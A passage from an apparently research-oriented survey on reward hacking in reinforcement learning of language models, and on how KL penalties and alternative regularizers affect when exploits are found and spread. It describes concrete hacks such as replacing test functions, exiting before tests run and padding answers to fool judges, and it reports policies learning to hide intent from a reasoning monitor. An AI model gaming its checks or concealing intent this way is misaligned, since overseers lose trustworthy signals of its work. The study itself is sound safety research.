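| 1 in a million | 0.03 | 13.1 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 | 8.7 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 6.5 nats |
| 1.2 in 100 | 307 | 4.1 nats |

Fine-tuning could thus make discovery almost certain while cutting the divergence needed for full exploitation by two thirds. The divergence falls partly because fine-tuning moves the reference model. A penalty would then hold the policy near a model that already cheats occasionally. Measuring divergence from the model before fine-tuning would keep the penalty for cheating high, but it would also penalize the arithmetic skills that fine-tuning taught.

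Khalifa and colleagues measured how often the models cheated and showed that contamination caused the cheating in one of them. They did not measure the exploit's exact probability before reinforcement learning, or the policy's divergence during it. They list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so it is unclear whether a divergence penalty was active. The divergence explanation is an inference from their results.

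Data from the same study complicate this account. Qwen2.5-3B had a cheating rate of about 60 percent after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19 percent when it was first fine-tuned on the set with 5 percent contamination. The correct examples in that set may have improved the model's arithmetic enough that cheating added less reward. Fine-tuning can make an exploit more likely at the start of reinforcement learning while also reducing its reward advantage.

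Synthetic documents can seed an exploit, as demonstrations can. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four models that were trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning. All four went on to exploit the environment, although their training prompts didn't mention cheating. One was Llama-3.1-8B, which had resisted in Countdown-Code, so its resistance there was evidently not a fixed property of the model.

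### Which exploit a policy takes up first

If a reward has several flaws, the starting probability of each exploit should help determine which one training amplifies first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this on math problems, using a second language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, including a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

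Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell into any of the 14 families of exploit that the researchers tracked. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on data in which each exploit replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and rotated these percentages between runs.

Before each run, the researchers calculated an exploit's *exposure* by multiplying the number of rollouts per step by the probability that a rollout contains the exploit and the probability that the judge accepts it. With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that appears in 4 percent of them and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of about 5 rewarded responses per step.

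A policy took up an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs, and the most common at the start in only two. In six further runs with just two exploits, one was more common and the other more readily accepted, and the exploit with higher exposure again spread first every time.

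Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the time before it began, which agrees with the earlier plateau derivation. Lyu and colleagues counted exploitation as starting when the exploit's share of test answers showed a lasting rise of 5 percentage points. Before that point, each exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

Three control runs without seeded exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps. At the model's natural rate of exploitation, a judge that accepted every exploit would have rewarded only about eight exploits in a run of that length. Much longer training might have produced a different result.

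Problem difficulty also mattered. In all 12 runs the policy was training on hard problems. An accepted exploit on a hard problem carried about 2.6 times as much weight as one on an easy problem, because it was often one of the few successes in its group. High-exposure exploits on easy problems did not spread.

In three of four runs where the more common exploit spread first, an exploit that the judge accepted more often had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses contain the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts more often can still become more common. Developers who close the currently dominant loophole may therefore be left with a more effective one.

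This is the most direct evidence that starting probability affects discovery, because the researchers changed it deliberately. But they tested a single small policy on exploits they already knew, and in the main runs the seeded exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. They also used no KL penalty and did not report divergence. By their definition, exploitation can begin very close to the reference. For example, if a judge always accepts an exploit, raising its share from 4 to 9 percent adds about 0.02 nats of divergence.

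### What else determines when exploitation begins

The probability of cheating at the start of training is a poor predictor of when cheating becomes common if other parts of training differ. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution but didn't show it the function, so the model could write its own. They defined *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated or tried to.

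A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset than one that cheated less. Even from the same starting model, onset depended on the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem and the order of the problems. More rollouts could lead to earlier onset, as the sampling arithmetic would suggest. Starting with easy problems also tended to make onset earlier, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped together later in training, when there were few honest successes to compete with cheating.

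These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits within the same run. The learning rate, the problems and the number of rollouts can explain why onset comes earlier in one run than in another, but not which exploit spreads first within a run, because every exploit in a run shares them.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct, cheating and other responses for each problem. It samples some responses, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from earlier runs, including how cheating on one problem affects later cheating on others. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset of cheating for eight training setups of the larger one, with an average error of 11.3 percent.

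Using five real runs of a setup to predict the median onset in five others gave an average error of 23.5 percent. Chance alone can therefore shift onset considerably, even when the model, reward and training settings are identical. A single run without an exploit is weak evidence that the next run won't have one.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, onset came 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The default KL coefficient was 0.001, but the paper reports onset in training steps, not nats of KL divergence, so we can't tell from it how far each policy had moved from its reference model when cheating took over.

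*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training, tested starting probability more simply. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden extra reward if the story contained a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
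|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The share of stories containing "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent at step 100 and was still rising. The experiment doesn't support Prime Intellect's broad conclusion that no level of rarity makes an exploit safe, only slower to emerge. If the batch size of 128 refers to stories, the model would write "Tuesday" about 20 times in 100 steps even without a training effect. A one-in-a-million word would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all in the same 100 steps. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1 in 640, so the estimate of how often the model wrote "Tuesday" before training may be based on a single story.

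In a second experiment, the model had to follow several writing rules, and the secret word was "silver". The word reached half of responses fastest, in 38 steps, when the model got credit for the rules only if it followed all of them, which it almost never did. It took 47 to 51 steps when the rules were so easy that the model already followed them, and 58 to 77 when the model could still gradually improve. The word earned reward on top of the task, so the model could still gain by using it even when the task was fully solved, whereas in Countdown-Code a model that has already solved a puzzle gains nothing by cheating. The smaller differences here may be due to chance, since onset varied so much between identical runs in *SimHack*.

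### Exploits within immediate reach

Some exploits are so close to what a model already does that it learns them in training before it learns the intended behavior. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of simple grid games for language models, which see the grid as text and choose one of four moves at each step. The prompt does not explain the goal or the reward. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the games.

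In the boat race, the agent earns proxy reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while true reward measures progress around the track. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, whereas completing laps earns a true reward of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models found this loop immediately in training and never sampled the lap-completing strategy.

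The researchers blame a failure to explore, which they attribute to the models starting out good at spotting nearby rewards. Another result suggests that exploration is only part of the explanation. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game. Its true reward was 48.4, but its proxy reward was only 24.1, barely more than the trained models earned from the loop. Even if the trained models had tried a lap, they would have had little incentive under the proxy to prefer it.

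A second game includes a shortcut across a forbidden tile. Crossing the tile always lowers true reward but lowers proxy reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a true reward of about 25 and a proxy reward of about 40, which is roughly the highest possible. The model therefore had little left to discover, and more exploration would not have helped unless the reward also changed.

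On this game, Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and a training method that gives credit to individual steps. The exploration prompts delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and the other changes made no difference. A small bonus for varied output didn't help either, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

In the boat race, a policy can discover the loophole with almost no divergence from random movement, but needs much more to exploit it fully. A policy that moved at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of making any given pair of moves, so it would soon step onto an arrow tile and back. Repeating that loop for all 50 steps of an episode would take 50 × log 4, or about 69 nats, of divergence. Training can build up this divergence gradually because each repetition earns more reward.

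Çağatan and Zhao trained the models with a KL coefficient of 0.01 but don't report how far the policies diverged from the reference model. The models did not start out moving at random. Before training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had average proxy rewards of −24 and −35 in the boat race, so they were not already performing the loop reliably. They may still have repeated it occasionally, and training could have reinforced those repetitions.

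An agent can also discover an exploit without its weights changing, and so without diverging from its reference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that play a series of text games with a planted loophole and remember earlier games. Three of the five models tested found the loophole, often only after several wins and losses. After using it once, they almost always used it again. Developers who sample a reference model only on single, fresh games would therefore underestimate how often it cheats in a long series.

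## Divergence penalties tested in language model training

Most experiments in the previous section kept the divergence penalty fixed or omitted it. Other experiments compared the same model trained on the same task with a KL penalty, without one, or with a replacement. These comparisons measure how much hacking and how much useful learning a penalty prevents, though most used small models and few penalty coefficients.

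### A weak penalty and a disclosed loophole

In June 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported training two open 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3-32b and Qwen-2.5-32b, on coding problems that the models solved less than 2 percent of the time. The environment had three loopholes that together gave the models a way to pass nearly every problem. The researchers described the loopholes in the system prompt and asked the models not to use them, but a successful hack still earned 4 points.

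The experiments used GRPO's form of the KL penalty with β = 0.02, and the penalty made up 2 to 3 percent of the training loss. Models learned to hack the reward with and without the penalty, in three runs per condition for Olmo and one per condition for Qwen. The penalty also made the models' written reasoning less faithful to what they did.

The earlier threshold, Δ/ln(1/q), predicts this failure. Honest attempts earned almost nothing, so Δ was close to 4, and keeping even a one-in-a-million exploit below half of responses would take a β of about 0.29. Because the prompt explained the exploits, they were probably much more common than that from the start, and the runs tested amplification rather than discovery. The conditions also strongly favored the exploit, since the models had almost no honest way to earn reward.

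### Penalizing change outside the training prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger divergence penalty stopped hacking. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The grader called a function, run_tests(), and let the model supply its own version. A response earned 3 points if it passed the real tests or if the model's own run_tests() ran without an error, plus half a point if its code compiled.

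| Training | Coefficient | Hacking rate, programmer prompt | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Accuracy, average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0 | 49.8% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.05 | 0% | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | – | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0.05 | 0.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

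The programmer prompt calls the model an expert Python programmer. Zhao and colleagues trained under this prompt in every case except inoculation prompting. The hacking rates count only responses that replaced the tests *and* got the problem wrong. The unpenalized model solved 45.4 percent of the problems and hacked on about nine tenths of the rest, so its hacking rate of 49.8 percent is close to the maximum. It hacked in 53.6 percent of responses even when the prompt told it not to.

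The KL penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the benefit of training. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model on all four prompts, and the average gain was 0.8 points instead of 4.5.

The formula for the best penalized policy does not explain why hacking stopped. With a reward of 3 and β = 0.05, that policy would cheat on any problem it couldn't solve, unless the reference model cheated less than about once in 10^26 responses. Training evidently stopped well short of that policy, after 200 updates, or about 51,000 rollouts if each batch contained 16 problems. The penalty may have slowed the policy's change so much that it never sampled the exploit, or never left the plateau that precedes a sudden rise. Zhao and colleagues report hacking rates after training, so their results can't show which happened, and a longer run might have ended differently.

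#### The alternative

*Persona-preserving regularization* also uses a KL penalty, but applies it under a different prompt from the one used in training. Zhao and colleagues argue that a language model's default persona, the assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, influences its behavior under every other prompt. If training changes this persona, the new behavior spreads widely. They therefore trained the policy under the programmer prompt, but penalized its divergence from the starting model only on responses it wrote without a system prompt.

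This method kept the whole accuracy gain and almost eliminated hacking, even under the programmer prompt, where no penalty applied. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made cheating less likely in general, which left fewer chances to sample and reinforce it during training. Their supervised fine-tuning experiments support this. When they trained Qwen3-4B directly on examples of hacking, the method cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5 to 10.7 percent, but hacking under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0 to 74.2 percent. The method apparently makes an exploit harder to discover but doesn't stop a policy from learning one demonstrated in its training data.

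Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may use the loophole, did worse. It is meant to keep the model from hacking later under ordinary prompts, but the hacking rate with no system prompt was still 23.3 percent and varied greatly between runs.

The comparison with the ordinary KL penalty has two weaknesses. First, accuracy varied by several points across only three runs, so the 3.5-point difference under the training prompt could be due to chance. Second, Zhao and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1 for their own method but reported only one for the ordinary penalty, which might have kept more of the accuracy gain with a smaller coefficient. With a weight of 0.01, their method limited hacking to 0.7 percent or less, except under a prompt that encouraged hacking, where the rate was 7.6 percent.

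### Why flat optima might keep a reward accurate

Instead of keeping the policy near a reference, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer it toward places where the proxy reward is accurate. An optimum is *flat* if small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the reward, and *sharp* if they lower it a lot. *Gradient regularization* favors flat optima by maximizing

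expected proxy reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of expected proxy reward with respect to the parameters and γ sets the strength. The training code calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two shows which way to go to make the gradient smaller.

The argument for this method is that if the policy's optimum is flat, slight changes to its responses shouldn't change the reward much, so the policy should rarely produce nearly identical responses with very different rewards. Such pairs indicate errors in the reward model. For example, suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 1 point, but gives the same answer 5 points when it contains some extra brackets. The true quality of the two responses can't differ much, so at least one of the scores must be wrong.

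Ackermann and colleagues make this precise for a reward model trained on comparisons. Call two responses a sharp pair if they are within distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The reward model's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

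where σ is the logistic function and P is the probability that two responses drawn from the policy form a sharp pair. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.022, whereas guessing at random gives a total loss of 0.69.

This shows that sharp rewards are inaccurate, but not that flat rewards are accurate. The proof that flat optima contain few sharp pairs also assumes a policy that adds normally distributed noise to a continuous action, which a language model doesn't do. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor an optimum that is flat but wrong, though they know of no proxy reward with this problem. The LeetCode grader may be an example, because almost any run_tests() that does nothing earns full reward, so small changes in how the policy writes the function would rarely lower the reward.

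The same limit appears in the two-option model, where the gradient is p(1 − p)Δ. This is largest when the policy uses the exploit in half of its responses and zero when it always or never uses it. Gradient regularization therefore slows the exploit's spread until it reaches half of responses, then speeds it up. While p is small, the effect is negligible, as it is for a KL penalty.

### Resetting the reference

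Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. By the earlier calculation for a replaced reference, five complete rounds at β = 0.3 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.06, a penalty too weak to suppress a one-in-a-million exploit with an advantage of 1.

In practice, the two were not equivalent. The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward, as in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets reached roughly the proxy reward the theory predicted, but its true reward was much higher than without resets. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for the best run with a fixed reference model. Resets also helped two of the three other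 models, by 8 and 16 points, and barely affected the third.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to what happens between resets. The gradient and the reward both rise quickly after each reset. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error fall with it. The next round starts from a policy that the reward model can score more accurately. Lowering β step by step while keeping the original reference also beat a constant β but did not beat resets, which suggests that gradually weakening the penalty accounts for only part of the benefit.

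### How both methods compare with a KL penalty

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. For instruction following, it shows win rates against reference responses, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
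| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Math, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Math, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
| Math, answer checked by rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
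| Math, answer checked by rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |

Hacking was clearest in the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a judge of the same size. The judge had the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent. In one run, the smaller policy added unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which confused the judge. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 prevented the collapse, and gradient regularization did even better.

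Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row, but its margin is uncertain. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole instruction-following experiment for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. In the math experiments, the team tuned neither β nor γ, but gradient regularization used a higher learning rate than the KL penalty, which may explain some of its advantage there.

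### Penalizing only suspect samples

GARDO, He and colleagues' method for image generators, combines periodic resets with the selective penalty described earlier. The penalty applies only to images that score much higher on the proxy than on two other reward models. GARDO also gives extra credit to good images that differ from others in their group.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks. One rewarded legible text in images, and the other rewarded the right objects in the right number, color and position. The table compares these proxy rewards with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that they did not use for training or for choosing suspect images.

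| Training | Text, proxy reward | Text, HPSv3 | Objects, proxy reward | Objects, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same with credit for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Penalizing every image protected quality but lowered proxy reward by 6 points on the text task and 13 on the object task. The selective penalty recovered that reward and prevented much of the quality loss. HPSv3 scores still ended below the original model's on both tasks, which suggests that some hacking remained. Rewarding variety raised the score above the original model's on the text task, but not on the object task. GARDO is therefore a better compromise than a uniform penalty for developers who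 mainly care about the proxy task, but the uniform penalty produced the images with the highest HPSv3 scores.

### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Staying close to the reference in one stage of training doesn't necessarily make the next stage safer. An experiment published in June 2026 first trained Qwen3-14B using DPO with a low, medium or high β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. It then trained the model online against three small reward models while tracking true accuracy on GSM8K. The higher the β in the first stage, the more hacking damage occurred in the second, measured as the gap between proxy and true performance.

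The proposed explanation is that a high β made the policy's responses less varied. These responses stayed in a narrow part of the reward models' training data, yet the three reward models' scores for them differed more, and online training exploited the reward models' errors faster. But with only three levels of β, the damage would rise with each level one time in six by chance. The result also concerns the policy that online training starts from, so it does not show that a stronger penalty *during* online training increases hacking.

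### What the estimator penalizes

A KL penalty discourages different behavior depending on how the training code estimates the divergence and where it uses the estimate. Shah and colleagues compare two estimates, −log r and r − 1 − log r, where r is a sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The gradients of these estimates imply the following for a single choice of token.

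| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −log r | Penalizes KL(π‖π_ref) | Adds noise but no penalty on average |
| r − 1 − log r | Penalizes KL(π‖π_ref) but *rewards* KL(π_ref‖π) | Penalizes KL(π_ref‖π) |

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on competition math. Subtracting r − 1 − log r from the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1, which makes sense because this partly rewards the policy for avoiding tokens the reference favors. Differentiating −log r made some runs unstable, while the other two combinations were stable.

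GRPO includes the penalty β(r − 1 − log r) in the loss and differentiates it, where r is a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Suppose training has raised the probability of an exploit's first token from one in a million to one half. A penalty of −β log r in the reward would deduct 13.1β each time the policy samples that token. For each such sample, GRPO's penalty instead pushes the token's probability down with a weight of β(1 − r), which is almost exactly β here and can never exceed β, however rare the token was under the reference.

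The difference is large for a rare exploit. In the two-option model, with an exploit that appears in one in a million reference responses and has an advantage of 1, the penalty exactly cancels the reward's push at these coefficients:

| Current share of the exploit | β needed with KL(π‖π_ref) | β needed with GRPO's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.072 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.054 | 0.01 |

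GRPO's version is thus weakest against an exploit that is just beginning to spread. At β = 0.05, it would stop the spread only once about 95 percent of responses used the exploit. UK AISI used this version, and Ackermann and colleagues also put the KL term in the loss. If Zhao and colleagues did the same, their penalty can hardly have prevented hacking by suppressing the exploit directly. It more likely slowed the other changes that led up to the exploit, although the calculation treats a whole response as a single choice.

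Shah and colleagues found that the form of the divergence penalty affects ordinary performance, though they did not measure hacking. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0 percent on a standard math test when they subtracted −log r from the reward, and 61.3 percent with GRPO's version of the penalty. On college physics, which the training data didn't cover, the scores were 50.8 and 42.9 percent. Accuracy generally fell as β rose in both cases.

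Many large training runs save time by using rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy. None of the four combinations gives the correct gradient on these rollouts, but when Shah and colleagues trained on them, the two stable combinations kept accuracy from collapsing with β as low as 0.005, while runs without a penalty became unstable. So developers may have a reason to keep a small penalty even if it does little to prevent exploits.

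### The cost of slowing every change

A KL penalty discourages unusual good solutions as much as equally unusual exploits, so whether it helps depends on how many of the available gains are exploits. In Ackermann and colleagues' math experiments, a coefficient of 0.05 lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8 points when a rule checked the answers, but raised it by 3.5 points when an unreliable judge checked them. For the larger model, the same penalty lowered accuracy by half a point with the rule and raised it by 54 points with the judge. To choose the penalty well, developers would need to know how exploitable the reward is, but they often find out only after a policy has exploited it.

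The image experiments show the drawback in a test of a skill that is hard to fake. He and colleagues trained the model to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for ten.

| Training | Correct, 1 to 9 objects | Correct, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

After 2,000 steps, the stronger penalty had blocked about three quarters of the improvement on the training task. The weaker penalty also slowed learning on that task but made almost no difference on the new task, drawing ten objects, so some of the improvement it blocked would not have carried over.

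The alternatives hold back less real improvement than the KL penalty because they use information it ignores, but each works only against exploits that differ from improvements in a particular way. GARDO works against exploits that fool the proxy but not the other reward models. Gradient regularization works against exploits that stop working after small changes. Persona-preserving regularization works against exploits that would also change the model's default behavior, and it assumes that learning skills mostly would not.

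A penalty should also outperform early stopping, which had much the same effect as a penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues do not report how accurate their unpenalized model was just before it began to hack, so an early checkpoint might have matched the penalized model's 0.8-point gain. In Ackermann and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, every method used early stopping, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points to the win rate, so there it had a benefit beyond that of early stopping. But GPT-4.1 nano both judged the responses and labeled the reward model's training data, so those win rates would not reveal any weakness that the judge and the reward model shared.

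## What is known from large training runs

Developers of the largest models usually can't afford to train them many times, changing one setting at a time, as researchers can with small models. They also choose which results to publish. Their accounts show that exploits arise in real training, but developers rarely report how far the policy had moved from its reference model when an exploit first worked.

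### Exploits in the developers' own coding environments

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes exploits from OpenAI's own training. A reasoning model had to write code that passed unit tests, and two hacks worked in every training environment. The first was to write code that quit before all the tests had run. The second was to raise an exception that made the test framework skip tests.

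A flaw shared by every environment is much easier to discover than a flaw in only one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training agents on over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. If a policy attempted each prompt 16 times, it would produce 1.36 million rollouts. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any rollout where it works would have a 74 percent chance of appearing at least once if it worked in every environment, but under a 0.1 percent chance if it worked in only one environment of average size.

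OpenAI's account is therefore good evidence that exploits can spread across tasks in a large run, but weaker evidence that divergence made them reachable. Code that exits early is short and common in ordinary programs, so the starting model may already have written it occasionally.

OpenAI found the hacks by having another model, GPT-4o, read the policy's written reasoning. When the team trained a policy against such a monitor, the policy could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. A drop in detected hacks can therefore mean that the monitor has stopped working.

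Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) also used real coding environments, but the researchers told a pretrained model about the hacks beforehand, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, instead of waiting for it to find them. The model then learned to use the hacks during reinforcement learning. The researchers needed a model that cheated because they were studying how learning to cheat changes a model's behavior elsewhere. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* uses the same two designs and treats the documents as a stand-in for facts about the testing environment that a model might pick up earlier in training.

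Because the model was told about the hacks in training documents or the prompt, this experiment is weak evidence about unaided discovery, with or without a divergence penalty. A reference model would normally know about the hacks too, because it would have read the same documents or would see the same prompt. The policy would then need to diverge less from the reference model to exploit the loophole fully, as with contaminated fine-tuning data. UK AISI's replication has the same limitation because it also disclosed the hacks.

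### Reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking by a policy trained against a learned reward model. For math, code and logic, DeepSeek used rules and tests instead of learned reward models, which it had found prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general requests, it used a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons labeled by another DeepSeek model.

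When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model, the policy's reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces programming contests fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but the helpfulness model does not score coding skill. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward, or it may have lost coding skill while learning to answer other kinds of requests. A fall in helpfulness as judged by people would have been clearer evidence of reward hacking.

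DeepSeek responded by applying the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. This limited how long the policy trained on those rewards, as early stopping would.

The results of this stage look good but are hard to interpret. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version, that the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The helpfulness model's training labels came from a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so the reward and the benchmark may share weaknesses. More reassuringly, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in the same stage, and human voters on a public site later ranked the model joint first after the site adjusted for style.

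### Which recipes keep the penalty

Published recipes differ on whether to include a KL term. *DeepSeek-R1* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* both include one, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that the Kimi team's 2025 recipe did too. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, later did the same. Two smaller projects from May 2026, *Aryabhata 2* and *DeepTool*, also trained without an active KL penalty.

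| Recipe | KL term | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Coefficient 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | Leaves room to explore while keeping training stable |
| Kimi, 2025 | Half the squared log ratio | – |
| *DAPO* | Removed | Long reasoning takes the model far from its start anyway |
| *UloRL* | Removed | Follows *DAPO* |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Kept, with a corrected estimate | Stability; the best strength varies by domain |
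| *Aryabhata 2* | Removed | Two models did not fit in the memory of two GPUs |
| *DeepTool* | In the printed formula, with a coefficient of zero | – |

*DAPO* argues that a penalty on divergence from the reference model is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning can diverge far from it. This explains why the penalty would hinder training, but it doesn't show that removing it is safe. Safety depends on *DAPO*'s reward, which compares a final answer with a known integer and leaves little to exploit. The argument for removing the penalty is much weaker for coding agents, whose tests can have loopholes.

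The evidence that removing the KL penalty helps is also thin. *DAPO* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a math competition from 30 to 50 by adding five changes one at a time, but removing the penalty is not one of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that a weak penalty or none can work better in domains such as mathematics, but gives no figures in its explanation.

### How little a small coefficient restrains

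*DeepSeek-R1* samples 16 responses to each question. If one uses an exploit and the other 15 fail, GRPO gives the exploit a weight of √15, or 3.9. If 15 use it and one fails, each exploit still gets a weight of 0.26. The KL term, in the form given in *DeepSeek-R1*, pushes an exploit down with a weight of at most 0.001. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common KL coefficient for training with checkable rewards. At that value, the weight on a lone exploit would still be almost 100 times the maximum KL weight.

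Replacing the reference model during training further weakens the divergence penalty's restraint. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Each of the 26 periods therefore began with zero divergence, and the penalty no longer discouraged what the policy had already learned to do. If developers closed a loophole just after a replacement, the penalty would slightly discourage the policy from abandoning the old exploit.

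The benefit that Ackermann and colleagues found in resets depends on the policy not having learned an exploit before the reset.

DeepSeek says it chose this design because the policy may need to diverge far from its reference model over thousands of steps, and because a penalty subtracted from the reward at every token could discourage long responses. For example, if the policy diverges by 0.01 nats per token and the coefficient is 0.001, a 1,000-token response loses 0.01 points and a 20,000-token response loses 0.2, out of 1 point for a correct answer. The larger loss is significant for a model that needs to reason at length. But Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence.

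### A correction that changes the penalty's direction

*DeepSeek-V3.2* changes GRPO's KL estimate in a way that should make it stronger against rare exploits. Let r again be a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The old estimate is r − 1 − log r, and differentiating it gives

(1 − r) · ∇log π.

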